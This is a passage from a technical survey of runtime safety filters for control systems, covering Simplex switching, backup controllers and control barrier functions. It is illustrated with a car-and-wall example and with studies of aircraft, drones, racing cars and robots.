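S = {x : h(φ(τ; x)) ≥ 0 for all τ from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) is in B}

Hobbs and colleagues call this the *safe backward image* of B. It is forward invariant under the backup controller as long as B is, because from any point on a recovery path, the rest of the path is safe and ends in B, where the system then stays. A finite-time prediction can therefore prove that the system will remain safe indefinitely under the backup controller.

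The wall shows how much this gains. Chun and colleagues use the same system with full braking as the backup controller and the backup set

B = {x : −x₁ − 2 − (x₂ + 1)²/2 ≥ 0}

Under full braking, the expression in B rises at a constant rate of 1, so the set is forward invariant. B is also very conservative. At a speed of 1, a car must be at least 4 units from the wall to belong to B, although it needs only 0.5 to stop. Because the expression rises by 2 in two time units, predicting that far ahead reduces the required distance to 2. Predicting 3.5 time units ahead reduces it to 0.5, the actual stopping distance. Faster cars need longer predictions. For a car moving towards the wall at speed x₂, the required distance equals the stopping distance once the prediction length T reaches 2.5 + x₂.

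Designers can recover safe space by predicting further ahead, which requires more computation and increases prediction error, or by using a larger backup set. If the backup set is too small for the prediction time, the filter intervenes more often than necessary. The computer checks the predicted path only at sample points, so it can miss a brief violation between them unless designers space the points more closely or add a buffer.

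Chun and colleagues enlarge the backup set itself. They use a sum-of-squares search beforehand to find a controller and a larger set from which that controller safely reaches B. A combined controller then makes the larger set forward invariant, so it can serve as the new backup set. In simulations of the wall, with the prediction time held at two units, the filter let the primary controller act noticeably longer before intervening. On a quadrotor model with four state variables, the filter intervened only slightly later. Chun and colleagues leave systems with more variables to future work, where they plan to use a more restrictive version of the sum-of-squares test that needs less computation.

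## Switching to a backup controller

A Simplex filter is safe only if it switches to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the system out of the unsafe set. If it switches too early or too often, it interferes with the task, so the timing of each switch matters as much as the quality of the backup.

### Testing the next state against a stored set

Hobbs and colleagues give two switching algorithms, and the earlier induction proof uses the first. In this algorithm, engineers store a safe set S that is forward invariant under the backup controller. At each step, the filter computes the candidate next state F(x, u_des). It sends u_des if that state is in S and the backup input otherwise, so the system never leaves S.

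The car and wall example again uses ten decisions a second and the safe set found earlier, where h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² for a car moving towards the wall. The car starts at rest at x₁ = −1.75, and the primary controller always commands full acceleration. After t seconds, the car's speed is t and its position is −1.75 + t²/2. At 1.2 seconds, the candidate next state is x₁ = −0.905 with a speed of 1.3, where h = 1.81 − 1.69 = 0.12, so the filter passes the command. At 1.3 seconds, the candidate is x₁ = −0.77 with a speed of 1.4, where h = −0.42, so the filter rejects the command and brakes. If it keeps braking, the car travels another 0.845 and stops 0.06 short of the wall.

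The filter needs to test the next state. If it tested only the current one, it would compute h = 0.12 at 1.3 seconds and allow another tenth of a second of acceleration. The car would then hit the wall at a speed of 0.65 despite full braking.

Designers can add a buffer by testing against a smaller set inside S. Hobbs and colleagues advise choosing a backup controller that returns the system to the smaller set from anywhere in the buffer, so that a small disturbance does not permanently use up the buffer.

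### Simulating the recovery

The other algorithm replaces the stored set with a backup set B and a simulation of N steps. The filter

1. computes the candidate next state,
2. simulates N steps of the backup controller from there,
3. sends u_des if every simulated state meets the constraints and the last one lies in B, and otherwise sends the backup input.

The states that pass this test form the safe backward image of B. That set is forward invariant under the backup controller, so the same induction applies.

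For the wall, Hobbs and colleagues use the backup set in which the car is on the near side and stopped or reversing. Braking from a speed of 1.3 takes 13 steps, so with N = 13 or more the filter brakes at the same moment as before. A shorter prediction makes this filter more cautious but still safe. With N = 10, it rejects any speed above 1, because the simulated car is still moving when the prediction ends. It switches at 1.0 seconds, and full braking stops the car 0.75 short of the wall instead of 0.06.

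The algorithm allows any form of backup controller. In one of the tutorial's examples, a chaser spacecraft has to stay half a kilometre from its target, and the backup controller solves an optimisation problem to find a path to a safe orbit. Any state from which the problem has a solution counts as safe.

### Giving control back

An *unlatched* filter returns control as soon as the desired command passes the test again. With the stored set, this happens to the car at 2.4 seconds, when it has slowed to 0.2. The filter allows one step of acceleration and then brakes again. The commands soon settle into a cycle of two steps of full acceleration and two of full braking, repeated every 0.4 seconds for as long as the primary controller keeps pushing. (In this model, full braking becomes reversing once the car has stopped.)

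This rapid alternation is called *chatter*. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators, interrupt onboard equipment and make the ride unpleasant.

One remedy is *hysteresis*, which sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. Suppose the filter returns control only when the car has backed one unit away from the wall. The chatter stops, but control still alternates, more slowly, because the primary controller keeps driving the car toward the wall. The car swings between the wall and a point two units back about once every six seconds.

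A *latched* filter keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. The condition may be a fixed time, a particular configuration of the machine or a decision by a human operator. The F-16's ground collision system, for example, continues its pull-up until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

The tutorial's example conditions for activating the backup, equations 22 to 24, appear to be reversed. As printed, the backup acts when the margin h(x) is at least a threshold ε, which is when the system is comfortably safe. According to the surrounding argument, the backup should act when the margin is below ε. In the simulated version, it should act when the predicted recovery fails to keep the required margins.

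Designers can also avoid the hard switch by *blending* the two commands, giving the backup more weight as the system nears the boundary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the two commands can cancel each other. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command sends the vehicle straight into the tree.

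### Several backup controllers

A car that can either brake or swerve is safe in more states than one that can only brake. With several backups, the filter can accept a command if any of them could recover from the next state. It has to store which one, because it must use that backup if it rejects the next command. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular approach in which the filter waits until only one manoeuvre would still work, then starts it just before it is too late.

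Jäger and colleagues tested the idea on a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Both backup controllers steer towards a point further along the path, one at 1 metre per second and the other at 1.5. Whether they can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. The researchers therefore divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and computed a safe set for each range beforehand, which took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. During operation, the filter estimates the curvatures ahead and requires the next state to lie in the safe sets for all of them. This check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

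The slower backup had the larger safe set, while the faster one recovered sooner on average. The filter could begin a recovery with the slower backup and finish it with the faster one. It never switched the other way during a recovery, so it could not alternate rapidly between them. In simulations with a fault that reversed the primary controller's steering, having both backups gave that controller slightly more room. The filter let the robot stray 0.44 metres on average before intervening, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when it had only one of the backups. The robot stayed within the 1-metre limit in all 1,000 runs of each set-up.

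The physical robot did much worse than the simulated one when the filter looked only one step ahead, as it had in the simulations. It strayed by 5 to 11 metres, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to dynamics missing from their model. When the filter looked 10 steps ahead, each backup alone kept the robot within the limit, but with both available, the robot exceeded it three times, by up to 11 centimetres, each time when the filter switched directly to the faster backup. Looking 15 steps ahead prevented all violations, but the robot then never strayed more than 0.68 metres, so the filter kept the primary controller from using almost a third of the permitted distance.

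### Nested filters

Aircraft control has several layers, and each may contain software that engineers cannot certify. Schierman's talk *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* describes four layers, which stabilise the aircraft, guide it along a path, choose the path, and assign missions to a fleet. Schierman proposes giving each layer a monitor that checks a contract. The contract states what the layer may assume about the others and what it must guarantee in return. These contracts are hard to combine because they take different forms. For example, a contract may limit the tracking error at the lowest layer but specify the order of events at the mission layer.

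The thresholds of different safeguards also have to be compatible. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a system with three safeguards: a filter for collisions and geofences, a separate monitor for limits such as angle of attack and speed, and a human safety pilot who backs up the filter. The filter has to work within the thresholds of both the monitor and the pilot. Otherwise, its evasive turn could exceed a flight limit and cause the monitor to interrupt the escape.

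### When recoveries conflict

Filters at the same level can also conflict, because each is shown to be safe on the assumption that its own backup will take control when needed. For example, a car may be able to stop before a wall ahead or accelerate away from a truck behind, but it cannot do both. Each filter can then be correct about its own hazard even though the car cannot avoid both hazards.

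*Integrated* designs handle the hazards together. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), for example, combines protection against the ground and against other aircraft. When two aircraft converge at low altitude, it rules out any manoeuvre that would avoid the other aircraft but hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues say that such integration produces better manoeuvres but adds greatly to cost and development time.

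NASA developed the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) with the FAA and the US Department of Defense, for existing general aviation aircraft and future autonomous ones. EVAA keeps its monitors separate, and each one outputs a request for a manoeuvre along with the consequence of ignoring it. A component called the Moral Compass selects the request with the most serious consequence. Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, classes a midair collision as loss of life, a drone's collision with the ground as loss of property, and the rules for keeping aircraft apart as behavioural. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, argue that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than a single complex one. They also add a second switch so that the monitors can still work when sensors or other components degrade.

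This design is weak when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. EVAA avoids the ground first, as a human pilot would, and may cross the fence. An integrated system might find a climbing turn that avoids both. The simpler design is still worth using if a farmer's field lies beyond the fence, but it may not be if the fence protects a busy approach path.

NASA left the monitors unintegrated in its first phase to see how they would interact. In flight tests that began in May 2017, a small drone following waypoints faced a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle, and EVAA passed control between the geofence and ground collision monitors. The demonstration shows that ranking by consequence can resolve a real conflict between monitors, but it is too small to show how often the ranking fails. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that the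 team moved from flight tests to linked simulators during the pandemic.

### Black-Box Simplex

The simulating filter is safe only if the real backup does what the simulated one did. An optimiser or a neural network may fail to produce a plan in time, or may produce a bad one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, deal with this by storing the last plan that passed the check. At each step,

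1. the primary controller proposes one command,
2. the backup controller extends it into a sequence of commands,
3. the decision module checks that the sequence is safe forever, assuming that the last command repeats,
4. the module replaces its stored sequence if the new one passes and keeps the old one if it fails,
5. the module sends the next command from the stored sequence.

The proof is again by induction. The system starts with a stored sequence of commands that is safe from the current state. After the system carries out one command, the rest of the sequence is safe from the next state, and the module replaces it only with another safe sequence. The proof therefore doesn't require either controller to be correct. For the car at 1.2 seconds, the stored sequence is to accelerate once and then brake. At 1.3 seconds, the module rejects a proposal to accelerate again and carries out the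 rest of the stored sequence, which is to brake.

A module that rejected every proposal would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the primary controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to recover, the backup finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately.

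In a simulation of 12 robots crossing a circle, the module rejected 10 proposals. The robots still reached their targets and never came closer than 1.724 units, against a limit of 1.7. Another case study simulated groups of F-16s flying towards each other. Its backup controller used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone. Black-Box Simplex, with a limit of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet.

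The safety argument now depends on the checker and its model. If the model includes disturbances, the checker has to track a set of possible states instead of a single path. For seven robots, this took only about 2 milliseconds. The aircraft simulations had no such uncertainty but needed more computation. A laptop simulated one F-16 at 55 times real speed, and the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. If the laptop simulated all 15 aircraft in turn, it could predict only about seven seconds of flight between commands. A real system would need faster code or several processors.

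### Real-time reachability on small racing cars

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested a different kind of monitor on one-tenth-scale cars. It assumes that the primary controller's current command stays fixed for one second and computes a series of boxes containing every position the car could reach in that time. If a box touches a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted position, the filter switches to the backup. The monitor has 25 milliseconds per decision. It starts with a coarse calculation and keeps halving the step size while time remains, which makes the boxes tighter. The primary controller regains control after 30 consecutive safe decisions, or 1.5 seconds.

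The researchers compared three primary controllers with and without the filter in simulated races lasting a minute each. The backup was a slower version of the controller that steers towards the widest gap. Their collision rates correspond to these numbers of runs:

| Primary controller | Runs with a collision, no filter | Runs with a collision, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
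| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The filter worked perfectly for the path follower but made the gap follower worse. With the filter on, the gap follower collided ten times, all at the lowest speed with fewer cars on the track. It had no collisions under those conditions without the filter. The backup controller's top speed was 0.3 metres per second and the other cars drove at 0.5, so they may have hit the slower car from behind, but this is only a guess.

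The remaining collisions are consistent with the Simplex proofs, because this design does not meet the proofs' conditions. The monitor predicts where the primary controller's command would take the car but never checks whether the backup could recover from there. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify the backup and that the car could enter a state from which every path ends in a collision. Predicting further ahead eliminated the collisions in later tests, but the backup then drove much more of the time.

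Uncertainty in the model had a similar effect. With exact parameters and the car's true position, the neural network drove 80 percent of the time. When the parameters could vary by 30 percent, it drove 45 percent of the time. When they could vary by 45 percent and the car had to estimate its position, it drove less than 2 percent of the time.

### Is switching too abrupt and too cautious?

Switching is abrupt, partly because the filter waits until the last moment to intervene. At 1.3 seconds, the car goes from full acceleration to full braking in a single step. Choosing the nearest safe command would hardly help in this example, because the gentlest command that keeps the next state in the safe set is 53 percent braking, and the step after that requires full braking anyway. For a smoother ride, the filter must intervene earlier, before it has to override the primary controller.

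Correcting filters may also chatter. Hobbs and colleagues say the filters' smooth output eliminates chatter, but Jäger and colleagues list it as a weakness of these filters, because small changes in the state near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off. A latched switch may be the better choice for a machine whose safe response is a full stop.

The criticism that switching filters are too cautious applies to some more than others. Most of the caution comes from small safe sets, short predictions and wide error bounds, which would also restrict a correcting filter. A simulation of four F-16s by Mehmood and colleagues shows how little a switching filter can interfere. The neural networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay much closer to their intended straight paths.

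## Correcting the command with control barrier functions

A control barrier function determines how early a correcting filter starts to act and how strongly.

### The barrier condition

In many models of vehicles and robots, the input enters the dynamics linearly:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the drift, the motion with zero input, and g(x) describes how the inputs act. The rate of change of h is then

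ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u

Nagumo's condition requires ḣ ≥ 0 on the edge of the safe set and nothing elsewhere. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a filter can hardly use it directly, because the edge has no volume. A computer that reads the state in steps would see the car inside the safe set at one step and outside it at the next. The *barrier condition* applies throughout the safe set instead:

∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

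The function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where the positive constant γ is called the gain. h can fall quickly far from the edge, where it is large, but cannot fall at all on the edge. With the linear choice, h(t) is never less than h(0)e^(−γt), so it can approach zero but never reach it.

A function h is a control barrier function if at least one permitted input satisfies this condition at every state in the safe set. Hsu and colleagues note that the value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability qualifies wherever it is differentiable. Occasionally, a control barrier function can be found from the physics of the system. For example, a spinning spacecraft keeps its rotational energy when its thrusters are off. If h is an energy limit minus the current energy, zero thrust always satisfies the condition, so h is a control barrier function.

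### Finding the nearest command

At each step the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u in U, subject to the barrier condition

The condition is linear in u, so the commands that satisfy it lie on one side of a plane. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, and standard solvers find the best solution whenever one exists.

With a single constraint and no input limits, the filter needs no solver. Let a be the value of ḣ + α(h) under the desired command, and let b = ∇h·g(x). Then

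u_act = u_des + max{0, −a/‖b‖²} b

If a is nonnegative, the desired command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter moves it by the shortest route to the plane.

For the car moving towards the wall, h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² and the barrier condition is −2x₂(1 + u) + α(h) ≥ 0, or

u ≤ α(h)/(2x₂) − 1

Suppose the car is one unit from the wall at a speed of 1, so x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1 and h = 1, and the driver asks for full acceleration. With α(h) = h, the filter requires u ≤ −0.5. In the closed form, a = −3 and b = −2, so the correction is −1.5, which changes the command from 1 to −0.5, and the car brakes at half strength. With α(h) = 5h, the limit is u ≤ 1.5, which is more than the engine can deliver, so the filter leaves the driver's command unchanged.

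The right-hand side is never below −1 inside the safe set, so full braking always satisfies the condition. This h is so a control barrier function whatever α is, and α affects only the timing. The table compares the two choices of α with the earlier switching filter. The car again starts at rest 1.75 units from the wall under a constant demand for full acceleration, and the correcting filters update continuously.

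| Filter | First intervention | Top speed | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting, α(h) = h | 0.66 s | 0.83 | 45% |
| Correcting, α(h) = 5h | 1.14 s | 1.19 | 99% |
| Switching | 1.3 s | 1.3 | 100% |

A low gain gives a gentle ride but slows the car long before it needs to brake. With a high gain, the correcting filter behaves almost like the switching filter.

### When the input acts on acceleration

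The function h for the car works because it includes the speed. The plain distance to the wall, −x₁, fails as it did in Nagumo's test, because its rate of change, −x₂, does not contain the command u. In any given state, the barrier condition then holds for every command or for none, so the filter cannot use it to select a command, even if the car has unlimited brakes.

Engineers say that such a constraint has *relative degree* two, because they must differentiate it twice before the input appears. A *high-order barrier function* turns the condition that the filter could not enforce into a new constraint:

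h_e(x) = ḣ + α₁(h) ≥ 0

The filter then applies the barrier condition to h_e, with a second function α₂. If h and h_e both start nonnegative and the filter always finds a command, both stay nonnegative. With gains γ₁ and γ₂ and a distance d to the wall, the two conditions are

x₂ ≤ γ₁d and u ≤ γ₁γ₂d − (γ₁ + γ₂)x₂

The first is a speed limit that falls in proportion to the distance. The second keeps the car within that limit.

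Constraints of higher relative degree need more rounds of the same construction. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) use a version with linear gains, called an exponential barrier function, in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) computes suitable commands from the measured output and its derivatives, without using f or g.

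### Aircraft that must turn

In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of barrier function can determine which manoeuvres a filter can use. Their aircraft model has seven state variables and three inputs: forward acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate. The filter had to keep the aircraft 30 metres from other traffic and 15 metres inside flat geofences.

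They began with a high-order barrier function. With a gain of 0.1 per second, it keeps the aircraft at least ten seconds from each limit at its current closing speed. When another aircraft approached from the right in simulation, the filter made the aircraft accelerate and climb out of the way, but never turn. An aircraft has to bank before it can turn, so the roll rate acts one derivative later than the other two inputs and does not appear in the condition. At a vertical geofence, the filter slowed the aircraft to a stop in midair. This met the safety condition because the model does not include a stall speed.

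The remedy was a technique called *backstepping*. The filter first computes a turn rate R_s that would be safe, and then penalises the difference from the actual turn rate R:

h_b = h_e − (R_s − R)²/(2μ)

where μ is a positive constant. The turn rate depends on the bank angle, so the roll rate now appears in the derivative of h_b. Since the penalty only lowers the value, keeping h_b nonnegative also keeps h_e nonnegative. In a simulation with one intruder and two geofences, the aircraft accelerated, pitched up and turned left to avoid the intruder, then turned right and flew along the fence.

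A simpler design also kept the aircraft safe in this scenario. It chose a safe velocity from the positions alone, and the existing flight controller tracked that velocity. Its safety guarantee holds only if the controller's tracking errors decay fast enough, and it used larger control inputs than the backstepping filter.

To use the closed form with several constraints, Molnar and colleagues combined them into one function. Taking the minimum would have put kinks in h, so they used a smooth approximation:

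h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh_N))

This approximation is never above the true minimum and is at most ln(N)/κ below it. With three constraints and the paper's κ of 0.007 per metre, the gap can reach 157 metres, so the filter may act as though the aircraft were that much closer to a limit than it is.

They also tested the backstepping filter on a detailed model of the X-62 VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, with a neural network as the primary controller. The filter avoided the other aircraft even though it used a much simpler model of the X-62. The simulation was set to stop if the X-62 exceeded limits such as those on angle of attack, and the researchers tuned the filter until the aircraft stayed within them. Their proof does not cover these limits or any limit on the inputs, and they left flight tests to future work.

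### The Robotarium

Georgia Tech's Robotarium is a robotics laboratory that anyone can use over the internet. Users upload a control program for the robots to run, then receive the results and a video. The laboratory filters every command because the programs may drive the robots into each other.

*The Robotarium* (2016) describes the filter, which keeps each pair of robots a minimum distance apart by adding one linear constraint per pair to the quadratic program. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and in one experiment ten robots swapped positions with the filter on. A project poster, *Secure Open Access Multi Robot Systems*, gives α(h) = γh³ as the limit on how fast h may fall. The cubic lets distant robots approach each other quickly and tightens sharply as they get close. The poster also notes that each robot only needs to consider those nearby.

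In *The Robotarium*, Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) report on a year in which the laboratory ran without constant supervision. Of 3,402 experiments submitted remotely, 0.76 percent, or about 26, failed and needed a person to step in. This is good evidence that a barrier filter can handle many different untrusted programs. But the figure covers all failures and also reflects new robots and software, so it does not measure the filter alone.

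The robots also pose an easier problem than a car or an aircraft. The 2016 design treats velocity as the input, as if a robot could stop at once. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls a system *passively safe* if it stays safe with zero input. In simulations of a robot with velocity commands and of a robot arm, Kim found no collisions with either a barrier filter or a naive rule that only required the next position to be clear of obstacles. When the robot had momentum, the naive rule led to collisions in 87 to 93 percent of trials.

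### When no permitted command works

Momentum can also make high-order functions fail. When the car is two units from the wall at a speed of 2, full braking is just enough to stop it. With both gains equal to 1, the high-order filter requires u ≤ −2, twice what the brakes can deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution. With both gains equal to 2, the program has a solution, but the filter allows the car to coast, and after even a moment of coasting, no braking can prevent a crash.

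The cause is the speed limit x₂ ≤ γ₁d, which rises in proportion to the distance, whereas the highest speed from which the car can stop is √(2d). Far enough from the wall, the high-order filter's limit therefore allows speeds from which the car cannot stop in time.

Kim's simulations show the effect of the gains. A robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 metres per second squared crossed a 10-metre square with ten round obstacles, in 100 trials per setting. These are the percentages of trials that ended in a collision:

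| Both gains | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 82 | 74 |

Low gains produced no collisions, although Kim cautions that a clean record in trials does not prove that a setting is safe.

Designers can avoid the problem by limiting the states for which they claim safety. In the wall example, the high-order filter always has a solution if the car's speed stays at or below 1/γ₁. Designers can also use a function that already accounts for the brakes, such as −2x₁ − x₂², but such functions are hard to find for complicated machines. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it "notoriously challenging" to verify a function under tight input limits and builds barrier functions from simulated backup trajectories.

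*Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (2026) studies systems that must reach a safe set by a deadline, which requires a constraint that tightens over time. It measures the available control by the "barrier authority" of a state, which indicates how fast the constraint can tighten there while some permitted input still satisfies it. The program has a solution exactly when the constraint tightens no faster than this. Margins for model error use up some of the same authority. In *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), these margins are largest at the start, when the least is known about the system, so they require the most from the inputs then.

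### Slack variables

Designers commonly ensure that the program always has a solution by letting it violate the barrier condition and penalizing the violation. They relax the condition by a *slack variable* s ≥ 0 and add a penalty ps² to the objective. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) objects that the resulting commands are no longer guaranteed to be safe. Setting the slack to zero restores the guarantee, but then the program may again have no solution.

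Relaxing the condition can make the car crash. When the car is two units from the wall at a speed of 2, and both gains equal 1, the relaxed condition is u ≤ −2 + s. If the driver asks for full acceleration and p = 1, the optimal solution is s = 1.5 and u = −0.5. The car then brakes at half strength when it needs full braking to avoid the wall.

A penalty of 2 or more gives full braking at that moment. But once the car has slowed to about 0.59, the high-order condition allows it to ease off the brakes, although it still needs full braking. Even with an arbitrarily large penalty, the car hits the wall at a speed of about 0.27.

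Slack is easier to justify as a last resort, since an imperfect braking command is better than none. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the program has no solution. Molnar and colleagues state that using slack or clipping the filter's output to the permitted range gives up the formal guarantee.

### Candidates and proofs

Many papers choose a function from the geometry of the obstacles, call it a control barrier function and cite the theorem that such functions keep a system safe. Kim argues that this reasoning is circular. The theorem assumes that at every state in the set, some permitted input satisfies the barrier condition. Unless someone has checked this, the theorem guarantees only that the system is safe if some controller can keep it safe.

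Kim proposes calling such a function a *candidate* until someone has verified it under the real input limits. Kim also criticises the common practice of stating a theorem for general systems and then testing it on robots with velocity commands. Those robots are passively safe, so the tests show little about machines with momentum.

The check is becoming more practical. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) considers inputs confined to a box or a ball. The input that most helps satisfy the barrier condition then has an explicit formula. Substituting it for u leaves an inequality in x alone, which a computer can try to prove. For the car moving towards the wall, this input is full braking, and the inequality reduces to α(h) ≥ 0, which is true throughout the safe set.

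*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which the program has a solution everywhere in the set. In one of its examples, a system with the same dynamics as the car must keep its combination of position and speed outside an ellipse. The program in this example has a solution for every positive gain, but only because acceleration is unlimited.

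### Conflicting constraints

Suppose a car is caught between a wall and a truck, where avoiding the wall requires u ≤ −0.5 and avoiding the truck requires u ≥ 0.2. Cohen and colleagues give a general test for such conflicts. If each constraint is written as cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0, the constraints are compatible if and only if every set of nonnegative weights λᵢ that makes the sum of λᵢdᵢ zero also makes the sum of λᵢcᵢ nonnegative. Here the constraints are −0.5 − u ≥ 0 and −0.2 + u ≥ 0. Weights of 1 cancel u and leave −0.7, so no command satisfies both. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) derives a similar test for two constraints when the inputs take effect after a delay.

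A filter can run such a test at the current state, but designers want to know in advance that no conflict will arise. Cohen and colleagues prove this for systems in which each output must stay between a lower and an upper limit, provided the system has as many inputs as outputs and can steer each output independently. The weights can then cancel only between the two limits on the same output, and what remains is proportional to the gap between those limits, which is positive. The program therefore always has a solution, which can be written in closed form. The solution also varies continuously with the state, which the safety proof requires. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulations of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Their proof assumes unlimited inputs, so it would not cover a car whose brakes are too weak.

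Collisions are harder to prevent in crowds. Kim simulated a robot steered by velocity commands among 20 moving obstacles, with 500 runs per setting. A barrier filter reduced collisions from 19.4 to 10.8 percent of runs. According to Kim, collisions remained because constraints from several obstacles can conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and because the filter acts only at intervals.

### Deadlock

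A filter can keep a robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose a robot heads straight for its goal, and a round pillar is centered on its path. At the pillar's edge, the primary controller commands motion straight toward the pillar's center, the filter cancels that motion, and the robot stops.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies where a filtered system can come to rest away from its goal. If the primary controller would reach the goal from anywhere without the filter, these resting points are all on the edge of the safe set, at places where the correction exactly cancels the motion that the primary controller would produce. They do not depend on α or on which valid function describes the set, so a designer cannot remove them by adjusting the gain.

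Whether these resting points trap the robot depends on their stability. The point behind the round pillar is a *saddle*, so a slight push to either side, which sensor noise would normally provide, sends the robot around the pillar. Other resting points are stable and trap every robot that comes near. For systems with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues show that the number of resting points is odd and that saddles outnumber the others by one. A single resting point is therefore always a saddle, but if there are three, one of them is not. They also construct a non-convex obstacle that creates a stable trap whichever stabilising primary controller the designer chooses.

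Filtered systems can also circle forever or drift without limit. Mestres and colleagues show that suitable filter settings prevent the drift under mild assumptions, and rule out the circling in systems with two state variables. To remove a stable trap, a designer may be able to change the primary controller or how the filter weighs changes to different inputs, since both affect where the resting points lie. If the obstacle's shape makes a trap unavoidable, the robot needs a planner that plans further ahead and chooses a route around the obstacle.

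## Filters that compute an escape route online

A simulated recovery shows whether the machine could escape and by how much margin. The simulating filter described earlier uses only the yes-or-no result. Filters that also use the margin can correct commands gradually, without a barrier function worked out in advance. They can also respect input limits, which Molnar and colleagues planned to add to their aircraft filter with this method.

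### The margin along the escape path

Let h describe the constraint and let the backup set B be the states where a second function, h_b, is nonnegative. As before, φ(τ; x) is the state that the machine reaches from x after running the backup controller for a time τ. The *implicit safety function* is the smallest margin along the simulated path, including its end point:

h_I(x) = min{ min over τ in [0, T] of h(φ(τ; x)), h_b(φ(T; x)) }

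The first term measures how close the path comes to violating the constraint, and the second is nonnegative only if the path ends in the backup set. The states with h_I(x) ≥ 0 form an *implicit safe set*. This set is the safe backward image of B, so it is forward invariant under the backup controller.

In the car-and-wall example, the backup controller is full braking, and B contains the states in which the car is on the near side of the wall and stopped or reversing. Then h_b is the smaller of −x₁ and −x₂. If the car starts one unit from the wall at a speed of 1, the simulated car stops half a unit from the wall and then reverses. With T = 3, it ends well inside B, so h_I = 0.5. With T = 1.2, the simulation ends just after the car begins to reverse, and h_I falls to 0.2.

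A better recovery enlarges the implicit safe set. In *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a heavy truck that must stay far behind lighter cars if it can only brake. It can follow much more closely if it can move into an empty lane before braking. They prove that adding such a manoeuvre never shrinks the safe set, because the filter can always skip it and brake at once. Their filter simulates only one of the available manoeuvres per step and tries the next when the current one is no longer possible. This keeps the computation small enough to run on the microprocessors of two quadrotors.

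### Backup control barrier functions

A *backup control barrier function* applies the barrier condition from the previous section to every point on the simulated path. The command u must satisfy

∇h(φ(τ; x))·Φ(τ; x)(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(φ(τ; x))) for all τ from 0 to T

along with a similar condition on h_b at the end point. The matrix Φ(τ; x) is the *sensitivity* of the path. Each entry gives the change in one state variable at time τ per small change in one state variable now. The left-hand side is therefore the rate at which the margin at that point of the path changes as the machine moves and the path moves with it.

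For the car, an extra unit of speed now puts the simulated car τ units further forward at time τ. The condition becomes

−x₂ − τu ≥ −α(d_τ)

where d_τ is the simulated distance to the wall at time τ. At τ = 0 the command drops out, which is the difficulty that required high-order barrier functions. At later points it has an effect. Suppose the car is one unit from the wall at a speed of 1, the driver asks for full acceleration, and α(h) = √(2h). The tightest condition comes from τ = 1, when the simulated car stops half a unit from the wall. There it reads −1 − u ≥ −1, so u ≤ 0 and the filter makes the car coast.

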